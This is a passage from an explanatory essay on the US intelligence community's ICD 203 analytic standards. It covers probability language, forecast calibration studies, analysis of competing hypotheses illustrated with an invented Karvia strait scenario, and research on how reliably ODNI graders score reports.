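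Using ICD 203's seven bands made the average score 0.7% worse. Using three equal bands, as if analysts were expressing probability through low, moderate and high confidence, made it 11.8% worse. Using two bands, which is roughly what a reader gets from "we judge" or its negation, made it 31.4% worse. The best forecasters, the "superforecasters" in the top 2% each year, lost more. ICD 203's bands worsened their average score by 6.1%, and three bands more than tripled that score. A few questions inflate these averages, but superforecasters' median losses were still 1.7% with ICD 203's bands and 54.7% with three.

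The 0.7% figure is therefore a good result for ICD 203, at least with ordinary forecasters. But it holds only if readers take every term to mean the middle of its band, and the reading experiments show that they often don't. It measures only what is lost when the analyst picks a word, and more is probably lost when someone reads it. The tournament also covered only future events, with forecasts made an average of 76 days before the question closed. Analysts often have to judge present facts, such as what is in the crates at Port Dern, or developments years away.

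### How accurate real forecasts have been

When forecasts include probabilities, anyone who records the outcomes can check their calibration, meaning whether events given a 75% chance happen about 75% of the time. This works for any source of probabilities, including a language model. It requires many forecasts, because a single miss at 75% could be bad luck.

The most detailed study of real intelligence forecasts is Canadian. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts in the government's Middle East and Africa assessment division made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had attached numbers from 0 to 10 out of 10 to their forecasts in internal drafts, and two experts from outside the division judged what had happened. In 94% of cases the forecast was on the right side of 50%. The average squared-error score was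 0.074, which breaks down as

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

The first number is the score a forecaster would get by giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened. The second is how much the analysts improved on that score by distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. The third is the small amount by which poor calibration worsened their score.

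Most of that loss came from underconfidence. Events that the analysts thought probable happened more often than they had forecast, and those they thought improbable happened less often. Replacing each number with a more extreme one from the division's scale, such as 90% for 75%, cut the typical gap between stated probability and outcome from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. (The researchers derived this correction from the same forecasts they tested it on, so it might work less well on new ones.) Underconfidence was greater on the harder questions and on the more important ones. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts learn to be cautious because they must defend their work to sceptical managers and readers. They consider underconfidence a less serious fault than overconfidence. That is probably right, but policymakers still got the most underconfident forecasts on the questions where clear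 ones would have helped them most.

Excluding some forecasts had little effect on the score. The researchers left out about 16% of the division's unconditional forecasts because words such as "could" or "might" were too vague to quantify. They also left out about a fifth of the forecasts that had numbers because the outcome was ambiguous. Adding back either group with middling values raised the score only to 0.097 or 0.090. A follow-up, Mandel and Barnes's *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2018), translated the words in 2,013 forecasts into numbers. It again found very good calibration with some underconfidence, and no evidence that easy topics explained the results.

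American results are fewer and less encouraging. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) summarises two studies. Nicholas Miller examined 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates and found that early ones were quite overconfident but later ones were better. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner examined 99 forecasts by US analysts on a range of subjects. These were overconfident in some areas, underconfident in others and poorly calibrated overall.

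Friedman found extreme overconfidence when he surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. They gave over 60,000 estimates of the chance that various statements were true. Statements they rated at 90% were true 57% of the time. Officials who used words instead of percentages did little better, since statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time. The average squared error was 0.280, which is worse than the 0.25 that officials would have scored by answering 50% to everything.

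These findings don't necessarily contradict the Canadian ones. Friedman's officials gave quick answers to 30 or 40 questions each, many outside their own field, and nearly three-quarters of them were serving military officers. The Canadian analysts wrote about regions they knew, had time for research and had managers who reviewed each forecast. Such review may remove overconfidence and even make analysts underconfident. Still, no agency can assume that its analysts are underconfident like the Canadians, and Mandel and Barnes warn other organisations not to copy their correction before studying their own forecasts.

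Reading about other people's overconfidence improves officials' estimates somewhat. Friedman had a randomly chosen group of officials read about earlier participants' overconfidence, which took them two minutes on average. They scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who had not read it (lower is better), but they would have done better still by answering 50% every time. Analysts could get much better feedback from their own record, but Friedman writes that the US intelligence community has traditionally resisted collecting such data systematically, for fear of exposing analysts to excessive criticism. ODNI's yearly grading also leaves out accuracy.

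### The case against numbers

Agencies keep using words even though numbers in the text work better, and the usual objection to numbers is false precision. Lowenthal asks how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance, apart from greater conviction, when both come from an analyst's gut feeling. In 2007 the National Intelligence Council explained that precise numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". Friedman and colleagues, who quote both, reply that their forecasters' extra precision did contain information. They are right, but for most of the forecasters the gain over ICD 203's seven bands was tiny, so Lowenthal is not far wrong on this narrow point. The better reply is that an analyst can give a number without claiming exactness, either by adding "give or take", as Kent did, or by giving a range such as "between 60% and 75%".

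Readers can also misread numbers. Mandel and Irwin warn that someone who reads "likely [55%–80%]" may think the analyst estimated that range for this particular event, when it is only the definition of "likely". The analyst might have 75–85% in mind, which straddles two bands. Mandel and Irwin therefore hesitate to recommend brackets, despite the gains in the experiments, and suggest giving only the analyst's own range. This would solve the problem, but ICD 203 seems to rule it out by requiring products that express likelihood to use the listed terms. An analyst could still add their own number alongside the term.

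Collins and Mandel found that when an event happened despite a low-probability forecast, forecasters who had used numbers kept more credibility than those who had used words. Agencies may fear the opposite, that they will look foolish if they print "20%" and the event happens. Forecasters who had used words kept more credibility when the low-probability forecast turned out right, and the format made no difference for high-probability forecasts. An agency concerned about its reputation therefore has no strong reason to prefer either format.

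Wintle and colleagues report that Alan Barnes, who promoted the use of numbers in the Canadian division, met resistance at first, partly because percentages might look like the result of scientific measurement. Analysts got used to writing "1/10" beside "very unlikely", and Barnes thought the numbers made people pay more attention to the judgments. He was describing his own project, and the division kept the numbers out of its finished reports. The trial shows that analysts can work with numbers and that managers can use them to track accuracy, but it doesn't show how a minister would use a figure like "7/10".

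## Considering alternatives and explaining changed judgments

If Karvia is "probably" preparing to close the strait, there is a 20% to 45% chance that it is doing something else. The rewritten paragraph mentions that the crates might be empty, but doesn't discuss what Karvia would be doing in that case. Under the fourth tradecraft standard, analysts should assess such alternatives, so that they have to weigh a favoured conclusion against another explanation. Under the seventh, they should tell readers when a judgment has changed, so that an agency cannot change its position without saying so.

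### What counts as an alternative

ODNI defines analysis of alternatives as "the systematic evaluation of differing hypotheses" to explain events, explore near-term outcomes or imagine possible futures. Products should identify and assess "plausible" alternatives, but the directive doesn't define "plausible". A sensible reading is that an alternative is plausible if it could account for the main evidence and an informed colleague might defend it. It should also conflict with the main judgment. Suppose the main judgment is that Karvia will close the strait in October. Predicting a November closure only changes the date. The hypothesis that the crates are for a naval exercise conflicts with the judgment, because it would mean that no closure is coming.

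The 2007 version of the directive called for alternative analysis "where appropriate", as quoted in the RAND review *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017). The current version drops those words and treats alternatives as particularly important when a major judgment involves significant uncertainty or complexity, or when an improbable event could have a large impact. An alternative can therefore deserve space even if the analyst thinks it very unlikely. Analysts still have some room to leave alternatives out, because they apply all the standards in a way that suits the product.

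A product that discusses an alternative should address factors such as its assumptions, its likelihood or its implications for US interests. The "or" means that an analyst could give a likelihood and stop there. The product should also name indicators that would make the alternative more or less likely. A good alternative for the Karvia paper might read:

> The crates may instead be for the navy's annual exercise. We think this unlikely because Karvia has not issued its usual warning to shipping, and because the official would have to be wrong about the president's approval. In that case, tankers would face a few days' delay but no closure. A late warning to shipping would make this explanation more likely.

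To write this, the analyst has to look for evidence that distinguishes a closure from an exercise, rather than just evidence of a closure. A secretary who hoped for an alarming paper also finds the harmless explanation on the same page.

### Testing hypotheses against each other

The record of the *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards Conference* notes that ICD 203 describes the characteristics analysis should have, but not how to conduct it. The best-known method for handling alternatives is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), a CIA technique from the 1970s that Heuer set out in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* begins with the problem that analysts commonly pick the answer they suspect is right, find evidence that fits it and look no further, without noticing that most of that evidence fits other answers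 too.

Under ACH, analysts first list possible hypotheses, preferably in a group of people with different backgrounds. They discard only those that the evidence disproves, so a hypothesis with no evidence in its favour stays on the list. A well-run deception, for example, would leave little evidence. Next they list the evidence, including their own assumptions and anything they would expect to see but don't. They put the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, and mark whether each item is consistent (C) or inconsistent (I) with each hypothesis.

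Suppose the Karvia analyst has three hypotheses: a closure, the annual exercise, and a bluff in which Karvia displays empty crates to win concessions.

| Evidence | Closure | Exercise | Bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 40 mine-sized crates reached Port Dern | C | C | C |
| Similar crates came in each of the last three Septembers, before the exercise | C | C | C |
| An official said in July that the president had approved a closure | C | I | C |
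| Karvia has not issued its usual exercise warning to shipping | C | I | C |
| The port is still selling foreign tankers passage for November | I | C | C |
| Crews moved the crates into a closed shed on the first night | C | C | I |

The first two rows drop out because they fit every hypothesis. Heuer's chapter compares such evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but says little about which illness it is. Probability theory gives the same result. For any piece of evidence,

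odds of closure against exercise afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of seeing the evidence if a closure is coming ÷ chance of seeing it if an exercise is)

If the crates are equally likely in both cases, the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. The rewritten paragraph's main evidence was images of those crates, which cannot distinguish the forecast closure from a routine exercise.

Analysts then work down the columns and try to disprove each hypothesis. The one with the fewest inconsistencies is provisionally the most likely. Consistent items count for little because a long list of them is easy to collect. Here, closure and bluff have one inconsistency each and exercise has two. Heuer warns that the count gives only a rough ranking and that the analyst must make the decision. Finally, analysts ask what would happen to the conclusion if a critical item were wrong, report the likelihood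 of every hypothesis, and name future events that would point to a different one. These last steps produce most of what a product should say about alternatives under the fourth standard.

The example also shows a flaw in the method. The crates' arrival every September is consistent with all three hypotheses, because a closure this year would not change what happened in earlier years. The method therefore discards this record, even though it is a strong reason to expect an exercise. Suppose that, on this record alone, the analyst would consider an exercise eight times as likely as a closure. Suppose also that the official's report is twice as likely under a closure as under an exercise, the missing warning is four times as likely, and the November sales are half as likely. If these three items are independent, together they favour a closure by 2 × 4 × ½, or 4 to 1. An exercise is then still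 twice as likely as a closure, although counting inconsistencies ranked it last.

### What the experiments found

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested ACH on 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation with an average of 14 months' experience. Half of them, chosen at random, first received half a day's training in the method. Everyone then had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew 12 facts about him, how common each fact was in each tribe, and each tribe's share of the population. The correct answer was the Conda tribe, which had a 46% probability.

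| What the analysts did | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 relevant facts | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well each fact separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
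| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

(The smaller totals leave out analysts whose answers the researchers could not assess.)

The training changed how analysts worked but did not make them noticeably more accurate. Both groups scored only a little above the 25% expected from guessing. Ignoring the population shares was a serious mistake. The Acanda tribe made up just 5% of the population, but an analyst who ignored the shares would have rated it about as likely as Conda, as dividing each tribe's final probability by its share shows.

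Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed ACH's central rule and counted inconsistent evidence alone. The experiment therefore tested how well ACH works as analysts actually use it, which is probably what an agency most needs to know. Heuer's chapter also recommends ACH for controversial issues because the matrix leaves an audit trail. But nine of the analysts reached conclusions that did not match their matrices, so a reviewer could not have relied on the matrices to show how the analysts reached their conclusions.

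The researchers supplied all four hypotheses, so the experiment could not show whether ACH helps analysts think of hypotheses they would otherwise have missed. Dhami and colleagues expect ACH to do worse on real problems, which are messier. That seems likely for weighing evidence, but it leaves open whether ACH helps people find hypotheses.

Other experiments have been similarly discouraging. Product on Purpose's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of thinking methods, summarises most of them and rejects ACH because of their results. Martha Whitesmith tested the version taught to UK intelligence analysts, using a scenario based on the intelligence about Iraq's weapons. She found no statistically significant reduction in confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) or in the influence of the order in which evidence arrived.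 Her groups were too small to give even a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized benefit, so this result alone is weak evidence. A larger experiment by Christopher Karvetski and David Mandel, with 227 participants, also found that ACH did not make people's probability estimates more coherent.

A 2024 study by Dhami and others tested the layout of the table on 161 people. The usual layout did not reduce confirmation bias, but listing the hypotheses down the side did. In a second study of 62 people, most of the Dutch military analysts showed no confirmation bias to begin with.

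The most recent experiments come from law. In 2025 Jana Otzipka gave 222 law students an ambiguous homicide case. Those who used the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) became more confident in their assessments of guilt, although there had been no confirmation bias for the method to correct. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, a 2026 study by Otzipka and Volbert, examined expert witnesses' tendency to favour the side that hired them, which is closer to politicization. In the study, 159 people with knowledge of credibility assessment acted as experts in a child sexual abuse case. According to Product on Purpose, this allegiance affected which evidence participants emphasised, and ACH did not significantly change their choice of evidence or their ratings.

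The favourable results are older and come from small experiments. In a study of 24 people that Dhami and colleagues describe, ACH reduced confirmation bias only among participants without analytic experience. A military study in 2000 found that structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one experiment and had little effect in another.

This is at most a weak argument against the fourth standard, under which analysts must consider alternatives but need not use a matrix. Still, an agency should not offer a completed matrix as proof that its analysts were unbiased.

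### Explaining a changed judgment

If the indicators for an alternative start to appear, analysts should change their minds and tell the reader. Under the seventh standard, a product should state whether its major judgments are consistent with earlier published analysis, depart from it, or are the first on the subject. It should also explain how new information or different reasoning led to those judgments. The explanation can be short but should not be boilerplate. A daily crisis report need only mention changes in judgment.

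For Karvia, two sentences would do:

> In June we judged that Karvia was unlikely to close the strait. We now think it probably will, because of the crates that arrived in September and an official's account from July.

A reader can see that the line has changed and that both pieces of evidence are newer than the June paper. If no new evidence had arrived and the line had changed because a new director disliked the old one, the author would have to either omit the explanation or claim that the reasoning had changed. A reviewer with the June paper could easily notice the omission. A false claim about the reasoning is harder to catch, but it gives colleagues who worked on the June paper something specific to dispute.

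Bias can also keep a judgment from changing. Under the 2007 standard, products were to exhibit "consistency of analysis over time" or highlight and explain changes, which made consistency look like the norm for good analysis. The current wording treats consistency and change alike. The directive's rule on objectivity adds that earlier judgments should not unduly constrain analysis when new developments call for a change.

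The standard compares a product only with published analysis, so it would not expose a manager who reversed the conclusion of a draft on a new subject. It can also miss small changes. An analyst could raise the chance of a closure from 57% to 79% while calling it "likely" throughout, and readers would see no change to explain. Over a year, a series of small, individually reasonable shifts could turn "unlikely" into "very likely" without any single paper looking suspicious.

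Someone has to read the whole series to catch an unexplained change of line. Artner and colleagues describe a procedure called an analytic line review, which some parts of the IC were starting to use. Reviewers read everything an agency published on a topic over a period, work out whether its main line shifted, and check whether it explained the shifts to readers. This looks like the best available test for such changes, though it still depends on what the agency chose to publish.

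### Showing disagreement

The seventh standard also covers disagreement. Analysts should fully consider significant differences in judgment, "such as between two IC analytic elements", and bring them to customers' attention. Otherwise, agencies writing a joint paper are tempted to agree on wording vague enough for everyone to sign, like the "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. If the Navy's analysts expect a closure and the CIA's expect an exercise, they should report both judgments instead of writing that "tensions may rise". The assessment of foreign interference in the 2020 US election included a minority view on China.

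Printed dissent also strengthens the protection of having separate agencies, because if a leader wins over one agency, the report can still name another that reached the opposite conclusion. But the directive's only example is disagreement between agencies, and the directive does not clearly entitle an analyst to a printed dissent when a manager in the same agency overrules them.

### Hard judgments

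Analysts could avoid these problems by never committing themselves, but the eighth standard rules that out. They should be as clear as they can about the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome, partly so that someone can later check whether they were right. A judgment such as "Karvia will act in accordance with its interests" would always be true and would help nobody. Artner and colleagues found much the same fault in a CIA paper, where a key judgment was a tautology.

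This rule also stops analysts from using alternatives to hedge. An analyst who describes a closure, an exercise and a bluff in equal detail, without saying which is most likely, has met much of the fourth standard but can never be wrong. Many scenario experts outside government prefer to leave out probabilities because readers tend to neglect the scenarios that look less likely. Analysts in the IC disagree about this. The eighth standard and the rules on likelihood both favour giving probabilities, rightly, because a secretary deciding whether to reroute tankers needs to know which outcome the analysts expect.

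### Token alternatives

An analyst who has already settled on a closure could satisfy the fourth standard like this:

> Alternatively, Karvia could abandon its plans. We think this unlikely. A change in the government's attitude would make it more likely.

This has an alternative, a likelihood and an indicator, but nobody could observe the indicator. It also assumes that Karvia planned a closure, offers no other explanation for the crates, and leaves out the exercise, which is the serious competing explanation.

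Token paragraphs on alternatives are easy to write because the person who picks the alternative usually favours the main conclusion. Deadlines and the lack of a definition of "plausible" in the directive also make them more likely. A grader can easily see whether a paper contains an alternative, but needs to know the subject to notice that a better one is missing.

In a RAND review, Artner and colleagues examined 63 papers from 2013 and 2014 by the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Intelligence Council. They found signs of structured techniques, such as scenarios or a check of assumptions, in only 18. Those 18 handled alternatives clearly better than the rest, which mostly assumed that current trends would continue, although a few from the council briefly mentioned other outcomes. Even the better papers often had indicators too general to measure. One council paper expressed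 only low to moderate confidence in its key judgment, yet the scenarios in its short box on alternatives did not directly contradict that judgment.

These are the reviewers' opinions of a small sample, and they do not show that the techniques caused the difference. Analysts who already want to explore several outcomes are probably more likely to use scenarios. The review's criticism of the agencies is better supported. Artner and colleagues found that the IC had strongly promoted structured techniques but made little effort to learn whether they improved analysis.

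Considering an alternative only as a formality may be worse than not considering one. Artner and colleagues cite research in which devil's advocacy, where someone is assigned to argue against a conclusion, sometimes made people more confident in the conclusion they already preferred. Otzipka's law students also gained confidence without a matching benefit. In both cases, people may have felt that their view had been tested, even though the test was not very demanding.

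Artner and colleagues want analysts to explain how they chose their scenarios, use observable indicators, and revisit the scenarios later, as one CIA paper in their sample did. They also suggest rewarding analysts for exploratory papers that circulate only inside the IC, since senior readers often lack the time to follow several opposing arguments. In *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*, Niemoczynski (2025) argues that techniques in Heuer's tradition concentrate on bias and neglect errors of inference. He recommends abductive reasoning, which means looking for the hypothesis that best explains the evidence.

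Psychologists mostly want agencies to adopt methods that have done well in experiments. Dhami and colleagues suggest asking analysts how they would react if a piece of evidence had pointed the other way. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, tested training in an experiment on most of one European country's risk analysts, with good results. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, found that Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) did not improve accuracy, but that recalibrating analysts' probabilities and combining them across analysts cut error by 61%.

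That is a large gain, but combining probabilities only helps with hypotheses that someone has listed. If every analyst overlooks the exercise hypothesis, averaging their probabilities will not add it. Training would also do little about an analyst who deliberately leaves out the best rival hypothesis. Real dissent is more promising here, because an analyst at another agency who believes the exercise hypothesis has a reason to argue it well. Readers need to know whether the dissent is real. In one CIA paper in the RAND sample, two teams argued for opposing outcomes, but the paper did not state whether the analysts really disagreed or were only arguing assigned positions.

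## How reports are graded against the standards

The officials who grade finished reports are responsible for spotting token alternatives. The CIA had a grading staff in the 1980s, according to Riehle, and the 2004 Act extended the practice to the whole IC. The U.S. Code bars ODNI's reviewers from producing reports themselves. ODNI's directive also requires every agency to run its own grading programme, with the standards as the main criteria, and to send ODNI a status report each year.

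### From finished report to score

ODNI's graders use a 26-page rubric called the *Rating Scale for Evaluating Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, which does not appear to be public. The most detailed public account is a 2019 blog post by Tim van Gelder, a member of a University of Melbourne project that tested the scale. For each of the nine tradecraft standards, graders get a definition, short instructions for awarding 0 (poor), 1 (fair), 2 (good) or 3 (excellent), and about a page of further advice. The accuracy standard instead uses the levels "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", which seem to describe how firmly a report's judgments are stated rather than whether they turned out to be right.

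Suppose the Karvia paper turns up in ODNI's random sample. Two graders each read the finished text, score it and write comments explaining every score. They can also use the comments to make allowances for a tight deadline or a short format. The two then agree on one set of scores, a third grader checks the result, and the scores go into a database that ODNI uses for statistics. Neither van Gelder nor Riehle, who describes the same steps, mentions graders looking at drafts or at intelligence the analyst left out.

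The Defense Intelligence Agency's evaluation board works in much the same way. Every six months it picks reports at random and has two analysts from outside the author's division grade each one. This keeps close colleagues from grading one another, but the graders may know too little about the subject to notice a missing alternative.

That board would not send the Karvia paper's score to its author. The agency reports scores only in aggregate, to show managers and trainers which standards analysts struggle with. ODNI also publishes some high-scoring reports each year as models, Bishop writes, and it has handed out tens of thousands of lanyard cards listing the standards.

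How seriously an agency grades its work can depend on one manager. When Riehle became responsible for counterintelligence analysis across the Defense Department in 2011, he found a grading programme that produced little usable data. He revived it, but it did not last long after he left.

### Three assumptions

Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, argue that the case for ICD 203 depends on three assumptions. Different people must be able to apply the standards consistently. The standards must capture good reasoning, so that well-reasoned reports score higher than badly reasoned ones. Good reasoning must also lead to accurate judgments. Their two experiments tested the first two assumptions.

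The first assumption concerns inter-rater reliability, the degree to which different graders give the same report the same score. Researchers usually measure it with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between reports rather than disagreement between graders. A coefficient of 1 means that graders agree completely, and 0 means that their scores give no information about whether one report is better than another. By convention, researchers call anything below 0.40 poor, 0.40 to 0.59 fair, 0.60 to 0.74 good, and 0.75 or more excellent.

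In the first experiment, 41 postgraduates in London graded 27 reports on invented intelligence problems, three people to a report. They had about half an hour to read the scale but did not practice using it. In the second, 36 other postgraduates spent 45 minutes in groups of two or three, agreeing on grades for a practice report. Each then worked alone to grade one of 13 reports from the first experiment. To test the second assumption, the researchers compared the students' scores with ratings by members of the Melbourne project, whom they treated as experts. They also tried two ways of combining the separate grades into one overall score, either adding them up or requiring minimum grades on each standard.

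| | No practice | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of three graders, grades added | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Reliability of three graders, minimum grades | about 0 | 0.49 |
| Correlation with experts, grades added | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Correlation with experts, minimum grades | 0.26 | 0.51 |

Practice seems to have helped a great deal, but the evidence on reliability is weaker than it looks in the table. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.61 in the first row runs from −0.10 to 0.89, which is consistent with anything from almost no agreement to almost perfect agreement. The design of the second experiment probably also inflated its results, because everyone in a practice group then graded the same report. If one group had settled on a harsh reading of the scale, its report would have received uniformly low scores, and that shared harshness would have raised the coefficient as if it were agreement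 about the report. The researchers had also picked the 13 reports that caused the most disagreement the first time, and agreement on those would probably have improved somewhat by chance.

The closer match with the experts modestly supports the second assumption. It suggests that people who have practised with the scale can roughly tell good reasoning from bad, at least on puzzles that contain all the information needed to solve them. But the experts belonged to the team that had produced the reports and knew the problems well. Marcoci and colleagues also give a reason for doubt. ICD 203 tells analysts to use techniques that reveal and reduce bias, but a review by Stephen Coulthart found credible research on only three of 12 common techniques, and consistent success for only one.

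They left the third assumption for a later study. They quote the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who called it a "massive institutional bet" that analysts who follow the process will be more accurate. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) go further and hypothesize that current best practices could be lowering the quality of analysis. They blame the lack of evidence on agencies that trusted the common sense of respected insiders instead of testing it.

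### How many graders it takes

The follow-up, *Better Together*, gives firmer figures on reliability because all 15 graders scored all 64 reports. Marcoci and colleagues trained the graders together for two hours on sample reports. The graders then worked alone in supervised sessions over four days, each scoring the reports in a different order. They used eight of the nine standards, leaving out the one on explaining changed judgments because the invented problems had no earlier reports.

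| Number of graders averaged | Reliability of the total score | Conventional label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | poor |
| 2 | 0.50 | fair |
| 3 | 0.61 | good |
| 6 | 0.77 | excellent |
| 15 | 0.90 | excellent |

So only about 37% of the variation in individual graders' scores came from differences between the reports. Averaging helps because graders' errors partly cancel out. If *V* is the variation that comes from the reports and *E* is the variation that comes from graders' disagreements, then averaging *k* independent graders leaves *V* alone and divides *E* by *k*:

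reliability of *k* graders = *V* ÷ (*V* + *E*/*k*)

With *V* at 0.366 and *E* at 0.634, the formula gives 0.366 ÷ (0.366 + 0.634 ÷ 15), or about 0.90, for 15 graders, which matches the table. For two and three graders, it gives slightly higher figures than those measured.

Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three graders per report. Three is a bare minimum, because their reliability ranged from about 0.42 to 0.80 depending on which three were chosen. Dropping the standard on visuals raised reliability to 0.76, almost as much as doubling the number of graders. But this result may not carry over to real reports, because visuals hardly mattered for these problems.

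ODNI also uses three graders, but the first two discuss the report and the third then checks their work. ODNI does not average three independent scores. Discussion could correct a misreading or let the more forceful grader's view prevail, and the researchers leave open which effect is stronger. ODNI's graders have more experience than the students in these studies, but they also judge harder reports.

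Unreliable grades can still be useful when averaged over many reports. If ODNI grades 200 reports from one agency, the errors on individual reports should largely cancel, provided the graders don't become more lenient over time. A grade for a single report is much less reliable, which matters when officials cite the standards as grounds for retracting particular reports, as they did in 2026.

### What the scale rewards

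Graders can agree with each other and still reward the wrong things. Some of the graders in *Better Together* complained afterwards that the grading was box-ticking. One felt the scale "rewarded just putting headings and separating information". Another noticed that a report could get "fair" for giving a probability without explaining it, but lose marks for explaining it wrongly. An analyst who knew this would have a reason to explain less.

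Van Gelder thinks the standards are partly to blame. The first covers both sources and methods, so a grader must give a single score to a report that describes its sources carefully but ignores its methods. Other standards overlap. Much intelligence work involves finding the best explanation for the evidence by comparing rival explanations, so a report that neglects alternatives arguably also has a faulty argument. The scale would become longer if the first standard were split and vaguer if the overlapping ones were merged.

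He also objects that the scale treats all graders alike. Two pages on a standard may be too little for a novice, since whole textbooks cover how to assess an argument. An expert who could spot the one serious fault in minutes must still work through everything else. Doing that properly could take as much thought as writing the report, because the grader must work out which assumptions and alternatives the report should have covered.

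ODNI's scale does not specify whether or how to combine the grades. Suppose a report earns 3 on seven of the eight numbered standards and 0 for its logic. Adding the grades gives it 21 out of 24, while a report that is "good" throughout gets only 16. Multiplying them would give the illogical report 0, but it would also give 0 to an otherwise excellent report that got 0 for visuals. Van Gelder prefers rules, such as requiring excellent logic and at least "good" on everything else for a top rating. That is sensible in principle, but someone has to choose the rules, and minimum grades produced no measurable agreement among the unpractised graders in the 2018 experiments.

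In a later post, *What might an alternative to the ODNI Rating Scale be like*, van Gelder (2019) describes a different approach that he credits to his colleague Ashley Barnett. Graders would look for specific flaws instead of checking for every virtue. They would describe each flaw, say where it occurs and estimate how serious it is. A single fatal flaw would be enough to rate the report "poor". For the first version of the Karvia paper, a grader might write that nothing supports the October date. The analyst could act on that comment immediately, but a score of 1 for sourcing would be little help.

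This seems a better way to give feedback, and it would probably be faster for bad reports. Van Gelder was describing an early-stage method and gave no results, so it is an open question whether graders would agree more about flaws than about grades. He also accepts that reasoning is only one part of a report's quality.

### Whether grades have risen

Officials say that reports have improved against the standards. Riehle and Bishop repeat such claims about the Defense Intelligence Agency and the IC. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman quote Thomas Fingar, the first deputy DNI for analysis, as saying that data on thousands of products showed that "in aggregate, we're getting better". None of these claims comes with scores, and there appear to be no published figures showing how grades have changed since 2007.

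The DIA Office of Inspector General (2023) evaluated whether the agency's tradecraft programmes complied with ICD 203 and other rules, but its public summary mentions only that it made one recommendation. An article from NDU Press (2023), a military university's publisher, is more pessimistic than the officials and asserts that Defense Department intelligence as a whole has not met the directive's core principles.

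Even a published rise in scores would be hard to interpret. Analysts might be reasoning better, they might only have learned to write what graders look for, or graders might have become more lenient. ODNI could check for growing leniency by removing the dates from old and new reports, mixing them, and having the same people grade them all. That wouldn't show whether analysts were reasoning better or only writing for the graders.

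### Whether better grades mean better forecasts

ODNI has occasionally checked accuracy separately from the other standards. According to Riehle, a declassified 2016 report found that 87% of the IC's judgments about the future "tested accurate", compared with about 56% for the Office of Naval Intelligence. It also classed 45% of judgments as "unclear". These figures do not show whether reports with better grades were more accurate, but an agency that collects both grades and outcomes could easily check.

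The most direct published test is a Dutch study, *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts* (Manger and van der Weide, 2025). It used 105 reports that trainee analysts wrote on a four-week military course between 2018 and 2023. The trainees used public sources to make forecasts about real security issues. The researchers graded the reports on seven of ODNI's standards, for a maximum of 21 points. For the accuracy standard, they graded only how well a report identified the factors driving events. They then searched news archives to see whether each forecast event had happened.

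Reports with higher grades tended to have smaller forecast errors. The correlation between grades and squared-error scores was −0.36, a weak to moderate link. A report's rank by grade accounts for only about 13% of the variation in its rank by error (0.36 squared). The difference was clearer when the researchers ignored the exact probabilities and counted a forecast as successful if it was on the right side of 50%. Successful forecasts came from reports with noticeably higher grades than failed ones, but about a quarter of the successful forecasts came from reports with poor grades.

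Four standards showed no significant link with the squared-error scores: describing sources, separating evidence from judgment, considering alternatives, and relevance. Congress wrote the first three into the 2004 Act. This result undercuts the idea that higher grades on every standard should bring greater accuracy. The four standards can still be useful, since a reader needs to know about weak sources even if describing them doesn't improve the forecast.

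About a quarter of the reports gave their event an even chance. These reports had lower grades than the successful forecasts, and only 28% of their events happened, so many of the analysts were probably avoiding a commitment rather than judging the odds to be even. ICD 203's rule against avoiding difficult judgments seems well suited to this problem.

The study is a useful start, but it can't settle the third assumption. Trainees wrote the reports, and able trainees may write better reports and make better forecasts without either causing the other. Two graders agreed well on a test batch of ten reports but then divided most of the rest between them, so many reports had only one grader. The forecasts' deadlines had passed by the time of the study, and a grader who knew the outcomes could easily have found the reports with correct forecasts more convincing. Manger and van der Weide also wonder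 whether an American scale suits Dutch reports.

### Full marks for a slanted report

Suppose the Karvia analyst left out the images from earlier Septembers because a director wanted an alarming paper. If the paper offered a bluff as the alternative and included a good map, graders could still honestly give it 24 out of 24.

The scale also has no score for political independence, because it covers only the nine tradecraft standards. A grader who suspected pressure from the director could perhaps mention it in the comments, but could not reflect it in a score.

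ODNI's sample also leaves out papers that directors blocked or analysts never wrote. The graders work in an office under the DNI, so if the DNI pressured analysts, the graders would be judging the results of their own boss's interference.

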